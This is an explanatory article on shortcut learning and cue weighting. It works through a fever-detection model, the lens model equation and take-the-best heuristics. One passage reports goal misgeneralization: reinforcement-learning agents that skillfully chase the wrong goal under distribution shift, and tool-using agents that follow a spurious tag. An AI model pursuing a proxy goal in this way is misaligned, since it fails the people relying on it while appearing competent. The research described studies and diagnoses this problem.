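# How models that mix precise cues and loose heuristics generalize when the data change

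## Cues that agree in training and part later

A machine-learning model learns a task from inputs paired with the right answers, called labels. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Most inputs carry more than one signal of the right answer. For example, a photograph of a cow usually shows grass as well, so a model can learn to answer "cow" from either the animal or the grass. The model scores about the same with either signal while the two agree, but when they disagree, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach, its answer depends on which one it learned to follow.

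### A model that flags fever

Suppose a clinic wants a model that flags patients with a fever, using one photograph of each patient's face and a thermometer display. Fever here means a core body temperature of 38.3 °C or higher, whatever the cause. According to *The pathophysiological basis and consequences of fever*, the American College of Critical Care Medicine and the Infectious Diseases Society of America both use this definition. Under it, a good thermometer is always right. A flushed face is a decent sign of fever, but people also flush for other reasons.

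The developers train the model on 1,000 patients, half of whom have a fever. Later the clinic lends the model to a gym, which uses it to photograph 1,000 people as they leave.

| | Fever, flushed | Fever, not flushed | No fever, flushed | No fever, not flushed | Accuracy of a model that looks only at the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 495 | 5 | 5 | 495 | 99% |
| People leaving the gym | 10 | 0 | 500 | 490 | 50% |

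Face color and thermometer readings agree for 990 of the training patients, so a model that uses only face color gets 990 right. *Palmar Cooling as a Thermoregulatory Intervention* describes how exercise sends more blood to the skin to shed heat. At the gym, this gives 500 people red faces without a fever, so the two cues disagree half the time. The model's accuracy falls to 50%, and only ten of the 510 people it flags have a fever.

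A *cue* is any feature of the input that carries information about the right answer, such as a thermometer reading or a flushed face when checking for fever. The reading is a *precise cue* because it tracks the right answer closely and keeps doing so when circumstances change. The flush is a *coarse cue* because it is related to fever only roughly or only in some settings, so the relation can break. A *heuristic* is a decision rule that uses few cues and ignores the rest. "Flag every flushed face" is a loose heuristic because it relies on a coarse cue. "Flag every reading of 38.3 °C or more" uses just as little information and works well, so the flushed-face rule fails at the gym because of its coarse cue rather than its simplicity.

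*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes three measures psychologists use to judge how good a cue is, and applies them to a quiz task about which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The *discrimination rate* is the share of pairs in which a cue favors one city over the other. For the cue of having a soccer team in the top league, this is 30%, the share of pairs in which only one city has a team. *Cue validity* is the share of those pairs in which the favored city is larger, which is 87% for the soccer cue. Being the national capital has a validity of 100% but a discrimination rate of 2%, since only one of the 83 cities is the capital. *Redundancy* is the degree to which cues carry the same information, measured in the paper by the correlation between pairs of cues. The correlations among its nine city cues were mostly weak, with an average absolute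 value of 0.19.

Each fever cue favors an answer for every patient, so both have a discrimination rate of 100%. In training, the thermometer has a validity of 100% and the flush 99%, and the correlation between them is 0.98. At the gym, the validity of the flush drops to 50% and the correlation to about 0.10. These values drop because the population is different, not because flushing itself has changed. Validity describes a cue within some population, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein define it relative to a reference class, in their case German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

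The trouble arises because the precise and coarse cues almost always agree in training. Only ten of the 1,000 patients are *conflict cases*, inputs on which the two cues point to different answers, and the model can learn only from those ten that the face is the weaker guide. The gym has 500 conflict cases. The move from clinic to gym is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

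*Misgeneralization* is competent behavior under such a shift that follows the wrong cue or pursues the wrong goal. Its competence distinguishes it from a plain breakdown. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and received repeated penalties, even though the penalties were part of its input. Shah and colleagues count only the second case as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at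 the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. The face model at the gym is in the same position, since it still detects flushes without error and the correct reading is in every photograph.

Machine-learning researchers usually call this problem *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. One of its examples is a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. The classifier had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate, so it did poorly on scans from new hospitals. The problem is also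 called spurious correlation, confounding or Clever Hans behavior. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

### Three meanings of "precise"

The literature mixes three properties that a good cue may have, and a cue can have one without the others.

In research on perception, precision means low noise, and Hong, Badde and Landy (2021), in *Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception*, define a cue's reliability as the inverse of its average variability. When people locate a barking dog by sight and sound, the brain gives more weight to whichever sense varies less. This makes the combined estimate steadier, but not necessarily correct. A thermometer that always reads 1.5 degrees too low has almost no noise but misses most fevers. Hong and colleagues also make a point that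 matters for models: a single cue can contain information about its own noise, but not about its own accuracy. Only a systematic disagreement with another cue shows that something is wrong.

Researchers who study trained models more often have predictive reliability in mind. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call it *predictivity*, the probability that a feature on its own gives the correct training label. For the flush this is 0.99. They distinguish it from *availability*, how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A red face fills much of the photograph and the digits on the display are small, so the flush may well be more available even though it predicts slightly worse. They call the more predictive feature the "core" one and the more available but less predictive feature the "shortcut". These labels fit the fever model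 as described. They would not fit in a clinic with an old thermometer that is right only 97% of the time (with labels from a better instrument), because the flush would be more predictive there.

A cue is stable if its relation to the truth survives change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a model for medical diagnosis needs to capture causal phenomena that stay the same under intervention. They cite a model for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the label very well, but it would not be there once the model itself took part in the diagnosis. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that even a perfect correlation in the data can be spurious.

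That survey also separates two origins of a misleading correlation, and both apply to the flush. Some correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, and fever reddens some faces. Others come from how somebody collected the data. The 99% agreement in the clinic arose largely this way, because hardly anyone in the waiting room had just been running. A more varied sample of patients would have weakened the correlation without removing it.

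A cue's stability also depends on what the model is supposed to detect. *The pathophysiological basis and consequences of fever* notes that some sources reserve the word "fever" for a temperature rise that fever-inducing substances cause by acting on the hypothalamus, the brain region that regulates body heat. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* illustrates the distinction with a marathon runner, who can be hot without having a fever in this sense. If the clinic adopted the narrower definition, its thermometer would still be noise-free and highly predictive among ordinary patients, but it would be the coarse cue because it would raise false alarms among runners at the finish line. No one could discover this by inspecting the thermometer without first deciding what the model should count as a fever.

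### Three ways to use two cues

A model with two cues can use one and ignore the other. It can also add their contributions together, giving each cue a *cue weight*, a number that sets how strongly it affects the answer. Or it can use the precise cue by default and the coarse one only where the precise one is missing, noisy or uninformative. This is called *fallback*.

The difference between adding and falling back is easiest to see with numbers. Let the weighted model compute

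score = (reading − 38.3) + 0.5 × face,

where *face* is +1 for a flushed patient and −1 otherwise, and let it flag a fever when the score is above zero. Suppose the ten conflict cases in training are clear-cut: the five flushed patients without a fever read 37.0, and the five feverish patients without a flush read 39.5. The flushed ones score −1.3 + 0.5 = −0.8 and the others 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the model gets all ten right. It gets the remaining 990 right as well, because there both terms have the same sign. Its training accuracy is 100%.

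This model starts to fail at the gym, even though it uses the thermometer. It gives a flushed person a positive score at any reading above 37.8. Exercise raises both body temperature and skin blood flow, so readings just below the fever threshold are common among people who have just exercised. If 200 of the 500 flushed people without a fever have readings between 37.8 and 38.3, the model wrongly flags all 200.

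| Rule | Training | Gym, all displays working |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 99% | 50% |
| Thermometer only | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted sum of both | 100% | 80% |
| Thermometer, with the face as fallback | 100% | 100% |

The fallback rule makes no errors in the table, but the table doesn't test what happens when the display is blank. If the display is blank for 100 people at the gym, the rule relies on the face, and if it misjudges half of them, accuracy falls to 95%. The training data contained no blank displays, so they gave no indication of how the model would handle one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a related difference between substituting one cue for another and adding cues together. A rule that stops at the first cue that discriminates is unaffected by redundancy among the cues it never reaches, whereas a rule that adds up all the cues is always affected by redundancy across the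 whole set.

Three of the four rules score the same in training, and the face rule scores one point lower. The usual safeguard, a test on patients held out from training, does little to distinguish the rules. A fresh sample of 100 patients from the same clinic contains one conflict case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 100). Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a network trained to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or position in the image could each solve the training set, and all three would pass a test on similar drawings. The network had learned position, which became clear only when stars and moons appeared in new positions.

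D'Amour and colleagues call this situation *underspecification*. The training procedure could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, and nothing in the procedure selects for the one that will work elsewhere. They tested for this by training models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests performed differently on tests of specific weaknesses.

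They contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which the best possible score on the training distribution requires the misleading cue. The fever model is underspecified, since it can score 100% using the thermometer alone. The clinic with the old thermometer has a structural conflict, because the face is two points more accurate than the thermometer there, and a developer who insists on the thermometer alone has to accept lower measured accuracy. A better way of choosing among equally good models can fix the problem in the first clinic, but the second needs different data or a deliberate decision to accept the lower score.

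Examples in which cues conflict can reveal which cue a model uses when ordinary test scores cannot. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which color, shape and size all predicted the label perfectly. Each cue had a *match rate* of 100%, meaning that it agreed with the correct label on every training example. They then tested models on combinations left out of training. For example, if small objects, triangles and blue objects each had a different label in training, the label a model gives a small blue triangle shows which cue it uses. They also proved that a model that always follows one cue is right in only one of L cases when another cue defines the label and the test contains every possible combination equally often, including those seen in training. Here L is the number of categories, so with two categories the model scores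 50%.

Several lines of research bear on which cue a model will follow. Psychologists have studied how people weigh uncertain cues since Egon Brunswik's lens model, and have compared weighted sums with simpler rules such as take-the-best, which decides using only the most valid cue that distinguishes between the options. Theorists use the mathematics of training to explain why a model can rely on one cue over another that predicts as well or better. Experimenters vary how often the cues match and observe when a model switches from one to the other, and other researchers look inside trained models for the mechanisms that handle each cue.

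Tests of current systems put the cues in direct conflict. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures how 14 language models respond when an obvious cue, such as a short distance, conflicts with an unstated requirement of the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It places each instruction in scenery that training had paired with a different one, and counts how often the robot carries out the task that matches the scenery rather than the instruction. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) learned to use web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics, but every factual question in training also carried a particular answer tag. When the researchers attached that tag to a mathematics problem, the agent ran a web search.

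## The lens model: cue weights, cue correlations and accuracy

Psychologists studied how people use overlapping cues long before anyone trained an image classifier. A pathologist judging the severity of a cancer from a biopsy has several imperfect signs and cannot observe the outcome itself. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who began by studying perception, pictured this situation as a lens. The cues are in the middle, the truth is on one side and the person's judgment is on the other, with lines connecting each cue to both. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who, unlike Brunswik, had little interest in experiments or measurement.

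The two sides of the lens are symmetrical. The line between a cue and the truth stands for the cue's validity, which lens-model researchers measure as a correlation, whereas Gigerenzer and Goldstein measure it as the share of pairs the cue gets right. The line between a cue and the judgment stands for how much the person uses the cue. Achievement is the correlation between judgments and truth over many cases.

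In 1955, in an early application of the lens model, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. He then compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation, or achievement, was 0.47. Achievement alone doesn't show why the estimates weren't more accurate. The responses may have held little information about IQ, or the psychologists may have relied on the wrong features or used the right ones erratically.

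### The equation

The lens model equation separates these possibilities. It starts from two linear regressions on the same cues:

truth = weighted sum of the cues + remainder

judgment = weighted sum of the same cues, with the judge's own weights + remainder

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the version that became standard, which dates from 1964:

r_a = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

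- r_a is achievement, the correlation between truth and judgment.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the judge's own regression. It drops if the judge answers the same case differently on different days, and also if the judge steadily applies a rule that isn't linear.
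- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It rises above zero when the judge draws on something useful that the regressions lack, such as a cue the researcher left out.

The equation holds because least-squares regression leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. The predicted part of the truth can therefore covary only with the predicted part of the judgment, and the two remainders can covary only with each other. If truth and judgment both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Multiplying the correlation between the predicted parts by their standard deviations gives one term of the equation, and doing the same for the remainders gives the other.

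When C is zero, achievement is a product, so a single low factor keeps it low. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) uses the lens model to examine two explanations of why people are poor at detecting lies. One is that people rely on invalid cues, in which case G is low and better training could help. The other is that liars give few valid cues, in which case Re is low and training people to weigh those cues better would help little.

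The calculation needs only cues, correct answers and judgments, so it works for a language model's answers as well as for a person's.

### A judge with the wrong weights

Suppose the truth depends only on cue 1, plus some noise. The judge gives cue 1 a weight of 0.2 and cue 2 a weight of 0.8. Both cues have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The environment's prediction is then proportional to cue 1, while the judge's prediction is

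J = 0.2 × cue 1 + 0.8 × cue 2.

G is the correlation between J and cue 1. Their covariance is 0.2 + 0.8ρ. The variance of J is 0.2² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × ρ, or 0.68 + 0.32ρ. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

G = (0.2 + 0.8ρ) / √(0.68 + 0.32ρ).

The last column of the table gives achievement when the environment is fairly predictable and the judge fairly consistent (Re = Rs = 0.9) and C is zero.

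| Correlation of the cues | Covariance of J with cue 1 | Variance of J | G | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.984 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.520 | −0.28 | −0.22 |

A judge with the right weights would achieve an accuracy of 0.81 in all three rows. When the cues correlate at 0.95, putting four fifths of the weight on an irrelevant cue lowers accuracy by only 0.03. With the same weights, the judge does poorly when the cues are uncorrelated and worse than chance when they are negatively correlated.

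When a judge uses only cue 2, G equals ρ. The face-only fever model is an example, and its match with the thermometer is 0.98 in the clinic and about 0.10 at the gym.

"Matching" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because G compares predictions rather than weights. G is always high when the weights are equal, but it can also be high when they differ. Checking the validity of cue 2 wouldn't reveal the difference either. When the correlation between the cues is 0.95, cue 2 correlates with the truth at about 0.86 (0.95 × 0.9), even though the truth doesn't depend on it. N. John Castellan criticized the usual reading of G in 1973 and again in 1992. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problems he described in the studies they collected, but they suggest that one reason may be that many of the studies used artificial designs with uncorrelated cues. Their finding is therefore limited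 reassurance for anyone working with natural data.

### Why natural data hide the weights

A researcher could try to get around G by estimating the weights directly. Correlated cues make this difficult. Cue 2 consists of a part that cue 1 predicts and a part that it doesn't, and the second part has a variance of 1 − ρ². Only that part can show what cue 2 contributes on its own. With n cases and a noise variance of σ², the variance of an estimated weight is

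σ² / (n × (1 − ρ²)).

When two cues correlate at 0.95, 1 − ρ² is 0.0975, so the variance of each estimated weight is about ten times as large as with uncorrelated cues. A researcher then needs about ten times as many cases to estimate a weight as precisely.

When two cues are highly correlated, the data can show clearly that a judge relies on the pair but hardly show which cue the judge relies on more. Suppose there are 100 judgments, somewhat more than the average of 88 per person in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, and the noise varies as much as a single cue. At a correlation of 0.95, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.10, slightly better than the 0.14 for uncorrelated cues. The difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.63, against 0.14 for uncorrelated cues. The judge's true difference of 0.6 is therefore less than one standard error, whereas with uncorrelated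 cues it would be more than four.

The same formula applies to the other side of the lens, where a learner estimates the environment's weights from labeled examples. In the fever clinic, the correlation of 0.98 makes the variance of each estimated weight 25 times as large, so the 1,000 patients give about as much information about either weight as 40 patients with uncorrelated cues. But the formula multiplies noise, and these labels have none, because the good thermometer agrees with every one. A regression on the two yes-or-no cues would therefore still find the right weights, using the ten patients for whom the cues conflict. If a few of those ten had the wrong label, the estimate could shift considerably.

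### Sampling situations or designing them

Brunswik wanted psychologists to use *representative design*, which means sampling situations as they occur, with the natural correlations between cues intact. The idea grew out of a dispute about perception research in the 1930s, when many psychologists studied illusions and Brunswik thought they should study perception in natural surroundings. An illusion often works by separating cues that normally go together, so it can reveal a rule people use, but it is a poor guide to how well that rule usually works.

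The usual alternative is to construct cases in which the cues are uncorrelated. With 100 such cases, a researcher can estimate the judge's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 fairly precisely. But the researcher would also measure a G of 0.24 and might conclude that the judge is nearly incompetent, even though the same judge's G is 0.97 in everyday work. With representative cases, the researcher would measure the G of 0.97 but could not estimate the weights precisely.

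The constructed cases may also include combinations of cues that are rare or impossible in practice, so it is unclear what population the results describe. Karelaia and Hogarth make this criticism of many lens-model studies. Cues were uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory environments they could classify, and in none of the field environments. Every field study had more than three cues, compared with 24% of the laboratory studies. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues note that many studies cite Brunswik without using representative design.

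A representative sample is the right choice for estimating how well a judge will do if conditions stay the same. It is weak evidence of how well the judge will do if they change, because that depends on the judge's cue weights, which are hard to estimate when the cues are correlated. A representative sample of the new conditions would also work, but often nobody knows what those will be. Researchers then need cases that separate the cues, either sets in which the cues are uncorrelated or pairs of test items that differ in a single cue.

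### Using one cue in place of another

Correlations between cues let a person use one cue in place of another. This ability is called *vicarious functioning*, and Brunswik considered it one of the most fundamental principles of behavior. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the example of a tourist estimating the heights of skyscrapers in Manhattan. The tourist can count floors or compare a building with its neighbors. If another building blocks part of the view, the tourist can instead use the typical height of buildings in the district. Similarly, homing pigeons steer by the earth's magnetic field when clouds hide the sun.

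In the two-cue case, a judge who switches to cue 2 when cue 1 is missing has a match of ρ, which is 0.95 when the cues are closely correlated and zero when they are unrelated. This kind of fallback, such as using the face when the thermometer is blank, is one form of vicarious functioning. It works because the cues are correlated, which is also why wrong weights go unnoticed. If the correlation disappears, the fallback stops working and the wrong weights show up as errors.

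Redundancy can also make a judgment more reliable. Averaging two equally noisy readings halves the variance of the error if the errors are independent. But when cues share an error, their agreement gives false confidence. In an example from the Brunswik Society (2022), someone judges the average temperature of a US state from nearby places. The local readings agree closely, which makes the person more confident, but they barely reflect the variation across the state, so the judgment is highly unreliable. Stephen Broomell demonstrated the effect empirically in 2020.

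Regression handles vicarious functioning badly. A judge who uses cue 1 whenever it is visible and cue 2 otherwise has no single set of weights, so a regression over all the cases would return intermediate weights that describe none of the judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge this limitation and consider it a reason lens-model studies may not capture the effects of redundancy properly.

Scholten and colleagues try to model the switching. In their account, a person takes in whichever cues are present and gathers evidence from them until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. Evidence builds faster as the person learns how valid the cues are, and each additional cue takes a little extra time to take in. They fitted the model to choices and response times from earlier learning experiments. In weather prediction, a common task of this type, people see one to three of four cues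 on each trial, in 14 possible combinations, and learn from feedback. Scholten and colleagues also cite evidence that people's use of cues at first depends on how conspicuous the cues are rather than how valid, particularly when people know little about the environment. This resembles the effect of availability in trained models.

### How well people match their environments

The largest collection of results comes from Karelaia and Hogarth, whose working paper of February 2007 covers 259 environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. In the working paper, mean achievement was 0.55, with a G of 0.81, an Rs of 0.80, an Re of 0.79 and a C of 0.05. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers, and its abstract gives the same broad conclusions.

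The averages roughly satisfy the equation. The product of G, Re and Rs is 0.51, and the term with C adds about 0.02. The sum, 0.53, is a little below 0.55 because multiplying averages doesn't give the average of the products. Achievement correlated more strongly with G (0.77) than with Rs (0.52) or Re (0.40). G was almost unrelated to Re, so people matched noisy environments about as well as predictable ones.

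| Type of environment | Achievement | G | Rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Uncorrelated cues | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Some redundancy | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| High redundancy | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| All cues equally important | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Each cue outweighs all lesser ones together | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

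People matched the environment less well when there were more than three cues. They also did worse with redundant cues, the opposite of what Brunswik's argument suggests. This was partly because environments with many cues usually had redundant ones. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues and predictability, redundancy had no significant effect on achievement. A negative effect on G remained, but its significance depended on the regression method (p = 0.009 with one and 0.072 with another).

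The "high redundancy" category also begins at an average correlation of only 0.4. At that level, the judge with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has a G of 0.58, so poor weights still reduce accuracy considerably. We can therefore conclude little from the results about environments like the fever clinic, where the cues are almost interchangeable.

The last row of the table is closest to the two-cue case, in which one cue should receive all the weight. People in that row matched the environment less well and applied their own rule less consistently than people in environments where the cues mattered equally or differed less in importance. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people may approach a task with simplified expectations. Roughly equal weights are a reasonable default when nothing better is known, but a poor starting point when one cue matters far more than the others.

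The evidence on learning is more favorable to redundancy. With highly redundant cues, the product of G and Rs averaged 0.46 in environments without a chance to learn and 0.83 in those with repeated blocks of trials. With uncorrelated cues, the two figures were 0.72 and 0.73. Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that redundancy is crucial for successful learning, but the high-redundancy figures come from only 13 and 12 environments, and the comparison is between different studies. The two-cue calculation also implies that a high G in a redundant environment may mean either that people learned the right weights or that they learned weights that work only while the cues stay correlated. Testing the same people after the correlations change would distinguish the two.

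Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the correct answer after each judgment improved performance, once they accounted for differences in starting level and task. Information about how the cues relate to the truth did help. A model trained on labeled examples normally gets only the correct answers.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, analyzed a narrower set of 31 studies with 49 tasks, leaving out those in which people received feedback or could learn during the task. They argued that earlier averages were too low because errors in measuring either the truth or the judgment weaken the correlation between them.

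| Correction | Achievement | G | Rs | Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Measurement error and other artifacts as well | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The uncorrected achievement of 0.39 is close to the 0.44 that Karelaia and Hogarth report for tasks without learning. The corrections rest partly on assumptions. When studies gave no figure for the reliability of judgments, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann used 0.73 for medicine and 0.90 for education and psychology. Correcting for a judge's unreliability also removes some of the inconsistency that Rs is meant to measure. The higher row is best read as an estimate of what judges know, while the lower figures are closer to how accurate their actual judgments were.

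Averages also hide very large differences in accuracy between tasks. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had a correlation of about zero with how long the patients lived. Four weather forecasters predicted the next day's maximum temperature, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual maximum.

### Replacing judges with their own weights

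Because people apply their rules inconsistently, a regression fitted to a person's judgments often predicts the truth better than the person does. Psychologists call replacing the person with this regression *bootstrapping*. It sets Rs to 1, so the expected accuracy is G × Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this averages 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann report that the regressions gain 0.07 in achievement over the judges before corrections and 0.23 after. The second figure is too high because it subtracts the judges' uncorrected achievement of 0.39 from the regressions' corrected achievement of 0.62. Subtracting the judges' corrected achievement of 0.45 instead gives a gain of 0.17.

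Bootstrapping replaces the judge with a regression fitted to the judge's own judgments, which removes inconsistency but keeps the judge's weights. For the judge in the two-cue case, it would raise achievement from 0.78 to 0.87 when the cues correlate at 0.95. At a correlation of −0.5, achievement would fall from −0.22 to −0.25, because the regression applies the wrong weights more consistently.

### What the equation cannot detect

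Achievement is a correlation, so it ignores constant errors. A thermometer that always reads 1.5 degrees too low would score almost perfectly. Karelaia and Hogarth add that the method implicitly penalizes errors in both directions equally. However, a clinic may well consider a missed fever worse than a false alarm.

A linear regression can also miss information that judges use. C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth interpret the higher values as a sign that judges relied on information missing from the models. The overall average of 0.05 is probably too low, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed C was zero for the many experimental papers that didn't report it.

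If cues interact, a cue may not have a single weight. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to determine how important one cue is when a judge doesn't simply add the cues up. In the fallback rule, for instance, the face has no weight when the thermometer works and all the weight when it doesn't. Averaging over people creates a similar problem. If half the judges use only cue 1 and the other half only cue 2, the average weights are equal, though no judge weights the cues equally. Karelaia and Hogarth could not check how often this happens, because few of the studies they collected reported results for individuals.

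## When simple decision rules work and when they fail

A lens-model regression gives each cue one fixed weight, so it poorly describes a judge who turns to the second cue only when the first doesn't distinguish between the options. Take-the-best describes this kind of judge with a rule that chooses between options using only the most valid cue that distinguishes them. It often predicts about as well as regression, and psychologists disagree about why. They have seldom tested whether it still predicts well when the relation between the cues and the truth changes.

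### Three rules for comparing two cities

Take-the-best answers questions with two options, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Each cue is a yes-or-no fact about a city. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give these steps:

1. If you have heard of only one of the cities, choose it. If you have heard of neither, guess.
2. If you have heard of both, look up the most valid cue for each city.
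3. If only one city has the feature, choose that city and stop.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

The validity of a cue is R / (R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which it favors the right city and W is the number in which it favors the wrong one. A cue that favors the right city in three pairs, the wrong city in one and neither city in another has a validity of 0.75.

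Take-the-best needs only the order of the validities. *Tallying* doesn't need even the order, because it only counts the cues in favor of each option. Weighted addition multiplies each cue by a weight, such as its validity, before adding. Multiple regression is a form of weighted addition that adjusts the weights for correlations between cues.

The rules can disagree even on an easy pair. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, list the cue values for Hamburg and Dortmund. Both cities have a top-league soccer team, an intercity train line and a university, and both have been exposition sites. Only Hamburg is a state capital (validity 0.77), and only Dortmund is in the industrial belt (validity 0.56). Take-the-best finds no difference until it reaches the state-capital cue, then correctly chooses Hamburg. Tallying counts five features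 for each city, so it has to guess. Weighted addition also chooses Hamburg, because 0.77 is more than 0.56.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different amounts about the 83 cities. Take-the-best and tallying weighted by validity both averaged 65.8% correct, regression 65.7% and plain tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 possible cue values per pair. Two other linear rules averaged about 62% because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of. The gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these rules choose a recognized city over an unrecognized one.

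These simulations used the same cities to set the validities and to test the rules, so they don't show how well take-the-best would predict new cities. They do show that it loses only a little of the information in the cues. Lee and Zhang found that, with all cue values known, take-the-best got 74% of the German pairs right, against 80% for a method that memorized which combination of cue values usually belonged to the larger city.

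### Take-the-best as a weighted sum

Take-the-best uses only the first cue that discriminates between the options, but some weighted sums of all the cues always give the same answers. For example, three cues can have weights of 4, 2 and 1, from most to least valid, with each cue coded as +1 if it favors option A, −1 if it favors option B and 0 if it favors neither. If the top cue favors A, it adds 4, and the other two can subtract at most 3. If the top cue is 0 and the second is not, the second adds or subtracts 2, and the last can change that by only 1. The first cue that discriminates therefore always determines the sign of the sum.

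The same argument works for any number of cues, as long as each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, call such weights non-compensatory. They credit Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage with proving that take-the-best is the best possible rule when the true weights are non-compensatory.

If the true weights are 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker cues together outweigh the top one, so take-the-best makes a mistake only when the top cue favors one option and both of the others favor its rival. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight descriptions of an option and so 28 pairs, and only one pair has that pattern. Take-the-best gets the other 27 right, or 96%. Tallying is right whenever it doesn't tie, but it ties on six pairs and has to guess, so Hogarth and Karelaia put its expected accuracy at 89%. Tallying first and using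 take-the-best to break ties gets all 28 right.

The equivalence with a weighted sum depends on yes-or-no cues. The weighted fever model used the exact temperature, so a flushed face, worth half a point, could outweigh a reading just below the threshold. With a yes-or-no thermometer cue weighted at 1, a flushed face could never have outweighed the thermometer.

### A coarse cue that decides most cases

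Take-the-best may check a precise cue first and still use it to decide only a minority of cases. Suppose the precise cue has a validity of 0.9 but discriminates in only 20% of cases, while a coarse cue with a validity of 0.7 discriminates in 80% of the remaining cases. Take-the-best then decides 20% of all cases with the precise cue and 64% with the coarse one, and guesses the other 16%.

| What decides the answer | Share of cases | Correct, as a share of all cases | The same, after the coarse cue's validity falls to 0.4 |
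|---|---|---|---|
| Precise cue | 20% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Coarse cue | 64% | 44.8% | 25.6% |
| Guess | 16% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Total | 100% | 70.8% | 51.6% |

The coarse cue decides 64% of cases, more than three times as many as the precise one. When the coarse cue's validity falls to 0.4, total accuracy drops by 19 points to little better than chance. A rule that ignored the coarse cue and guessed in those cases would do better, at 58%. Raising the precise cue's validity from 0.9 to 1.0 would add only two points.

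A test made up entirely of cases where the two cues disagree would not reveal this weakness. The rule follows the precise cue in all of those cases, so the coarse cue would seem hardly to matter. The tester also needs cases in which the precise cue is missing or favors neither option.

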